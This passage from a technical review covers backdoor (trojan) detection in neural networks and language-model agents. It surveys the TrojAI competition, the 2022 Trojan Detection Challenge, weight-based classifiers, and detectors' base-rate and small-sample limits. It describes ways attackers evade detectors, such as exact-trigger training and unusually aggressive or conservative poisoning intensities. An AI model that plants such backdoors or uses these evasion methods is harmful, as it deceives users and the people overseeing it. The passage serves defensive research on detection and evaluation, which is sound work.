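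The search is the slowest step. *CLIP-Inspector* takes up to an hour to check 50 classes on a fast graphics card, and the tester has to repeat this for every member that might be backdoored, since a trigger recovered from one member won't expose an unrelated backdoor in another. The search also requires the members' weights. A tester who can only send inputs and read class scores can use only ordinary images or probes prepared in advance on other models.

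## Competitions and evaluation collections: what a reported accuracy means

Most of the detection rates so far come from researchers who tested their own method on models they had trained themselves. Competitions use larger sets of models, called evaluation collections. The organisers know which models are backdoored and mostly keep this secret. A score still applies only to models like those the organisers chose to include.

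### How TrojAI built its models

The largest of these competitions was TrojAI, which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started in 2020. NIST, the US standards institute, ran the detectors. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), reports 19,264 models in more than two dozen rounds, about half of them with a backdoor.

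| Kind of model | Number |
|---|---|
| Text classification, question answering and similar tasks | 6,882 |
| Image classification | 6,790 |
| Cybersecurity, such as malware detection | 2,568 |
| Reinforcement learning, such as game-playing agents | 1,912 |
| Object detection in images | 918 |
| Large language models | 194 |

Large language models make up only 1% of the collection, so TrojAI's results mostly concern older and smaller kinds of model.

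In a typical round, the organisers published some of the models, labelled as clean or backdoored, so that competitors could build a detector, and kept two other sets hidden. Competitors could submit their detector as a packaged program at most about twice a day, and NIST ran it on the first hidden set without an internet connection. The organisers used the second hidden set to check whether competitors had tuned their detectors to the first. In later rounds, the organisers published fewer models, in some cases only one clean and one backdoored.

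The triggers varied most. In the image rounds, a trigger could be a coloured polygon or a filter over the whole picture, and a model could have up to four triggers. Some worked only on one class, in one position or in one colour. In object detection, a trigger could make the model fail to detect a zebra. In language models, the triggers were characters, words or phrases. Some later language models answered the user's question correctly and then added an advertisement for a made-up product.

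The organisers trained models from scratch where they could, because different random starting weights lead to very different final weights. They had to fine-tune the large language models from public ones, which makes detection from the weights much easier because a tester can see how the weights differ from the public model's.

Some rounds had flaws. In March 2021, some of the supposedly clean models turned out to be poisoned, and competitors solved the round immediately. In one language-model round, the backdoors were very easy to find because the backdoored models had been trained on their trigger phrases so often that they completed them from the first word. For example, a model given "mercury" would continue with "laboratory thermometer".

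The organisers also held back 28,235 models, some as spares and some because they weren't accurate enough. Leaving out the inaccurate models probably helped the detectors, because false alarms were a major problem throughout the programme and, according to Reese and colleagues, often came from ordinary classification errors. Someone who tests downloaded models will also come across badly trained ones.

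### Scores by round

Reese and colleagues analysed detectors that had an AUROC of at least 0.85, met a similar standard for the accuracy of their probabilities, and could process more than half of the models. The table gives their average for some rounds. In rounds marked with an asterisk, the cut-off was lower because too few detectors met the usual one.

| Round | Task | Teams above the cut-off | Average AUROC |
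|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Image classification | 2 | 0.90 |
| January 2022 | Three language tasks | 4 | 0.88 |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 10 | 0.91 |
| September 2022 | Image classification | 6 | 0.92 |
| December 2022 | PDF malware | 10 | 0.95 |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 1 | 0.90 |
| August 2023 | Question answering | 3 | 0.94 |
| August 2023 | Game-playing agents | 5 | 0.99 |
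| November 2023 | Android malware | 5 | 0.95 |
| March 2024 | Botnet traffic | 1* | 0.81 |
| August 2024 | Windows malware | 2* | 0.72 |

The average can't fall below the cut-off, so the number of teams that passed is a better guide to how hard a round was. The two object-detection rounds have almost the same average, but ten teams passed the first and only one passed the second.

An average over a round can also hide the fact that detectors usually miss one kind of backdoor. In January 2022, the selected detectors were right about only 32% of the models with one kind of phrase trigger, compared with 86% of the others. In a May 2021 language round, the figures were 47% for models with one kind of word trigger and 90% for the others. When the organisers tested existing detectors on their Android models, the best had an AUROC of 0.87 overall but 0.62 against one of the attacks.

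Detectors often didn't transfer between rounds. The organisers ran the detectors from each of three image-classification rounds in 2020 and 2021 on the models from the other two. Several that did well in their own round did poorly in the others, although one team's later entries transferred better than its earlier ones. Within a round, detectors often did better on the published models than on the hidden ones. They did about equally well on the two hidden sets, so competitors don't seem to have worked out the answers by submitting repeatedly.

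Reese and colleagues conclude that the two main ways to find a backdoor in a finished model are analysing its weights and searching for the trigger. Weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the tester has reference models. Trigger search takes more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models got larger. Both methods needed considerable rework for each new kind of task. Reese and colleagues consider finding backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

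They also found "natural" backdoors in clean models, similar to the inherent triggers described earlier. These backdoors make it harder to say what counts as a false alarm.

### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

The early TrojAI rounds used backdoors that were not designed to evade detection. In 2022, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues organised a competition, described in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2023), to find out how much harder detection becomes when the attacker tries to evade it.

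The competition's organisers trained 3,000 image classifiers for the detection task, half of them backdoored. They made the backdoored networks by fine-tuning clean ones and penalising differences from clean networks. They also trained each backdoor to respond only to its exact trigger, so that a search for the trigger couldn't succeed by finding an approximate one. In another part of the competition, entrants built backdoored networks that had to fool three existing detectors while keeping an attack success rate above 97%. The organisers used one of the best entries to make 1,000 networks for a final round.

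| Detector | AUROC, detection task | AUROC, final round |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse (searches for triggers) | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| MNTD | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| ABS (stimulates individual neurons) | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Winning entry | 0.9998 | 1.00 |

The changes defeated the existing detectors but not the new ones. The winner of the detection task computed simple statistics for each layer's weights and trained a standard classifier on them. One of the winning teams in the final round fed the weights directly into a neural network. Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that it may be hard to plant a backdoor without leaving a mark on the weights.

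The winners could learn from labelled networks that the organisers had made in the same way as the hidden test networks, which a tester in the field may not have. The backdoored networks had also had an extra round of training, so a classifier might have learned to recognise the extra training instead of the backdoor. Testing the classifier on clean networks with the same extra training would show which one it had learned to recognise.

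### Classifying the weights directly

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that uses only model weights and never runs the suspect model. If the models started from the same public model, the method first subtracts that model's weights. It then treats each weight as a separate feature and keeps the 1,000 that individually best separate the clean training models from the backdoored ones. A logistic regression multiplies each of these weights by a coefficient and adds up the results.

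The table compares the method's AUROC with that of the best other entry in each TrojAI round.

| Round | Linear classifier | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022, object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022, image classification | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| February 2023, object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| July 2023, game-playing agents | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| August 2023, question answering | 0.97 | 0.99 |
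| August 2023, game-playing agents | 0.89 | 1.00 |

In the February 2023 round, the hidden models differed from the published ones in their triggers and in other ways. The linear classifier did hardly better than guessing, while a method that searched for triggers reached 0.93.

This suggests that the classifier learns how one set of backdoored models differs from one set of clean models, and that the difference can be specific to how the organisers made the models. Huster and colleagues don't know what the difference is. When they measured the overall size of the weights in one round, the clean and backdoored models overlapped almost completely, although a backdoored model might be expected to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier that used the size of each layer's weights was still right 64% of the time.

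The method also depends on how the networks were trained. Two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, so the same position in the weights can play a different role in each network trained from scratch. Huster and colleagues therefore sorted each layer's weights by value, which raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 for the 2022 challenge's digit classifiers. In TrojAI models fine-tuned from one public model, the positions already matched, and sorting lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one architecture.

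A new trigger alone doesn't necessarily defeat the method. In a test with 400 models that classify pictures of clothing, the researchers trained the detector on one trigger and tested it on another. With sorting, the AUROC was between 0.83 and 1.00. But they had made all 400 models themselves, using the same process except for the trigger.

The classifier generally needed about 50 labelled models of the same architecture, so, like other methods that rely on reference models, it best suits a tester who knows the training recipe.

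### Training a backdoor harder or more gently

An attacker can make a backdoored model that falls outside the range a collection covers without inventing a new kind of trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) first tested three detectors on 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI's January 2022 round, half of them backdoored. Two of the detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, search for a trigger, while the third, the Meta Classifier, uses statistics of each layer's weights, as the winner of the 2022 challenge did.

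| Detector | Backdoored models detected | Clean models passed |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 81% | 96% |
| DBS | 69% | 83% |
| Meta Classifier | 69% | 100% |

They then trained their own backdoored models at three intensities:

| Intensity | Poisoned share of the training data | Learning rate | Training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the attack success rate reaches 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |
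| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the attack success rate reaches 70% |

All of these models were about equally accurate on clean inputs. The researchers tested each detector on two datasets with three kinds of trigger, for a total of 18 combinations of detector, dataset and trigger. In 12 of them, both the aggressive and the conservative backdoors were harder to detect than the moderate ones. In the worst case, the Meta Classifier's detection rate on a hate-speech dataset dropped from 100% to 0%. PICCOLO's detection rate on a film-review dataset was close to zero even for moderate backdoors, so changing the dataset alone can be enough to defeat a detector.

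The two extremes cause different problems for a trigger search. Aggressive training makes the model respond only to the exact trigger, so near matches produce no signal to guide the search. With conservative training, the search can reach the trigger, but the model responds too weakly for the detector to flag it. Aggressive training also moves the weights much further than in the models used to train the Meta Classifier.

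Some of these settings were fairly close to those in the original collection, where the poisoned share ranged from 1% to 10% and the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00004. The length of training was very different, as hardly any of the hidden models in that round had trained for more than 25 passes.

Yan and colleagues report false alarms for the 140 TrojAI models but not for their own experiments. This omission is common, as Pichler and colleagues point out. Without false-alarm figures, a reader can't tell whether a detector with a high detection rate is flagging most models.

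### Using a detector on a different model

Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, tested how well a detector built for one language model works on another. The detectors examine records of what an AI agent did, including which tools it used, how long each step took and how much data it handled. The study used 1,198 of these records from agents running on six language models, half of them with simulated backdoors. Sanna simulated the backdoors by putting malicious examples in the agent's instructions or tampering with its tools, not by changing a model's weights.

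A detector trained on records from one language model was right 92.7% of the time on new records from the same model, but only 49.2% of the time on records from the other five, where guessing would give 50%. Timing varied greatly between the models, and some of that variation may be due to the servers they ran on.

Sanna tried three ways to cover all six models:

| Approach | Accuracy |
|---|---|
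| Six separate detectors that vote | 62.8% |
| One detector trained on records from all six models | 89.8% |
| The same, with the model's name as an additional feature | 90.6% |

Voting fails because only one of the six detectors is accurate on the model in question, and the other five, whose votes are nearly random, can outweigh it. Suppose that one is right 92.7% of the time, the other five are each right 49.2% of the time, their errors are independent, and a coin decides ties. The vote is then right 62% of the time, almost exactly what Sanna measured.

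Adding the model's name made little difference. If Sanna tested these approaches on a fifth of the records, as in the main experiment, a difference of 0.8 percentage points is about two records out of 240. The pooled detectors were also trained on records from all six models, so their results don't show how well they would do on a seventh model.

### Most alarms can be false

Even if a detector works as well in practice as it did on the collection, a tester can trust its alarms less when fewer of the tested models are backdoored. Half of the models in most of these collections are backdoored, but in a real batch the share may be one in a hundred or far lower.

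DOBEL's reported accuracy was 98.9%. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 98.9% of backdoored models and 98.9% of clean ones, and a tester runs it on 10,000 models, 100 of which are backdoored. It would flag about 99 of the backdoored models and about 109 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about 48% of the flagged models would be backdoored.

The general formula for the share of alarms that are right is

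*πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*),

where *π* is the prevalence, *s* is the share of backdoored models that the detector catches, and *f* is its false-alarm rate. The table applies it to this detector and to three others from this section.

| Detector | Half backdoored | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98.9% right on both kinds | 99% | 91% | 48% | 8% |
| PICCOLO, on the TrojAI models | 95% | 69% | 17% | 2% |
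| DBS, on the TrojAI models | 80% | 31% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Agent detector that uses the model's name | 93% | 59% | 12% | 1% |

Sanna works through a similar case, in which 1% of 10,000 daily agent sessions are backdoored. The detector would miss seven of the 100 backdoored sessions and flag 703 harmless ones. The study reports that 92.9% of the detector's alarms are right (its precision), but that figure holds only when half of the sessions are backdoored. In this case, precision would be 12%.

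When malicious models are very rare, false alarms far outnumber correct detections. The Hugging Face scan described at the beginning found five malicious repositories among 3.27 million. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1.1% would flag about 36,000 harmless ones.

Checking the 208 flagged models with a second detector can help. If that detector is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, 99% of the models flagged by both are backdoored. But if both detectors wrongly flag poorly trained models, they will share many false alarms, and the second will rule out far fewer of them.

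### What a perfect score can hide

A detector can score well on a small collection partly by chance. Suppose it catches all 25 backdoored models in a test. If its true miss rate were *r*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *r*)²⁵, which is 5% when *r* is 11.3%. The tester can therefore rule out miss rates above 11.3% with 95% confidence, but the detector could still miss about one backdoored model in nine.

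The same calculation gives the highest miss rate that is compatible with a perfect score on other numbers of backdoored models:

| Backdoored models, all detected | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One of TrojAI's language-model rounds had only 12 hidden models. If half of them were backdoored, a detector could have caught all six and still miss 39% of backdoored models in a larger set of the same kind.

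The table applies equally to false alarms, where small errors matter more. The Meta Classifier raised none on the 70 clean TrojAI models, but its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 4.2%. At that rate, if 1% of models were backdoored, only 14% of its alarms would be right. Even a detector that never missed a backdoor would have to be tested on about 300 clean models without a false alarm to show that at least half of its alarms are right at that prevalence.

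These limits are valid only if each model is an independent draw from the population the tester cares about. If the 25 backdoored models all have the same trigger and come from the same training script, the result is weak evidence about other triggers and scripts.

### What a collection should vary and report

No collection can cover every case. For the February 2021 image round, Reese and colleagues estimate that the settings they examined allowed about 900 million models, but they had about 300. So it matters which settings the organisers vary, and whether they vary them separately. In that round, they hadn't controlled how often the training images contained fog and rain, and couldn't tell how much either affected detection. They balanced these settings in the September 2022 round and have more confidence in its results.

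Some kinds of trigger should appear only in the hidden models; adding more words or polygons of the same kind isn't enough. The results should list the detection rate for each kind, because a detector that finds 86% of backdoors overall may find hardly any of one kind, and an attacker would choose that kind.

Evaluation collections should include models trained at intensities outside the range developers normally use, since an attacker has no reason to stay within it. The experiments by Yan and colleagues suggest including both backdoors that barely work and heavily overtrained ones. The collections' creators should also publish each model's attack success rate, so that readers can tell a backdoor that escaped detection from one that hardly worked.

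Competition organizers should leave at least one architecture out of the training models. For detectors that monitor agents, they should leave out at least one underlying language model. Pooled training did well in Sanna's experiments, but only a test on a model excluded from training can show whether a detector would work on newly released models.

Clean models need as much variety as backdoored ones. Some should have unusual learning rates, little training data or poor accuracy, because such models are likely to cause false alarms. Others should go through the same steps as the backdoored models, with harmless data in place of the poison. A detector that flags those too is detecting the process rather than the backdoor.

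A collection in which half the models are backdoored measures both error rates efficiently, as long as the results report missed detections and false alarms separately, with the number of models behind each rate. Readers can then calculate how likely a flagged model is to be backdoored at the prevalence they expect, which they can't do from a single accuracy figure or AUROC.

The number of backdoored members should also vary across test ensembles, from none to a majority. Counting ensembles can overstate the size of the test. Sixty models can form more than five million different ensembles of five, but an error rate measured on all of them would still depend on the same 60 models.
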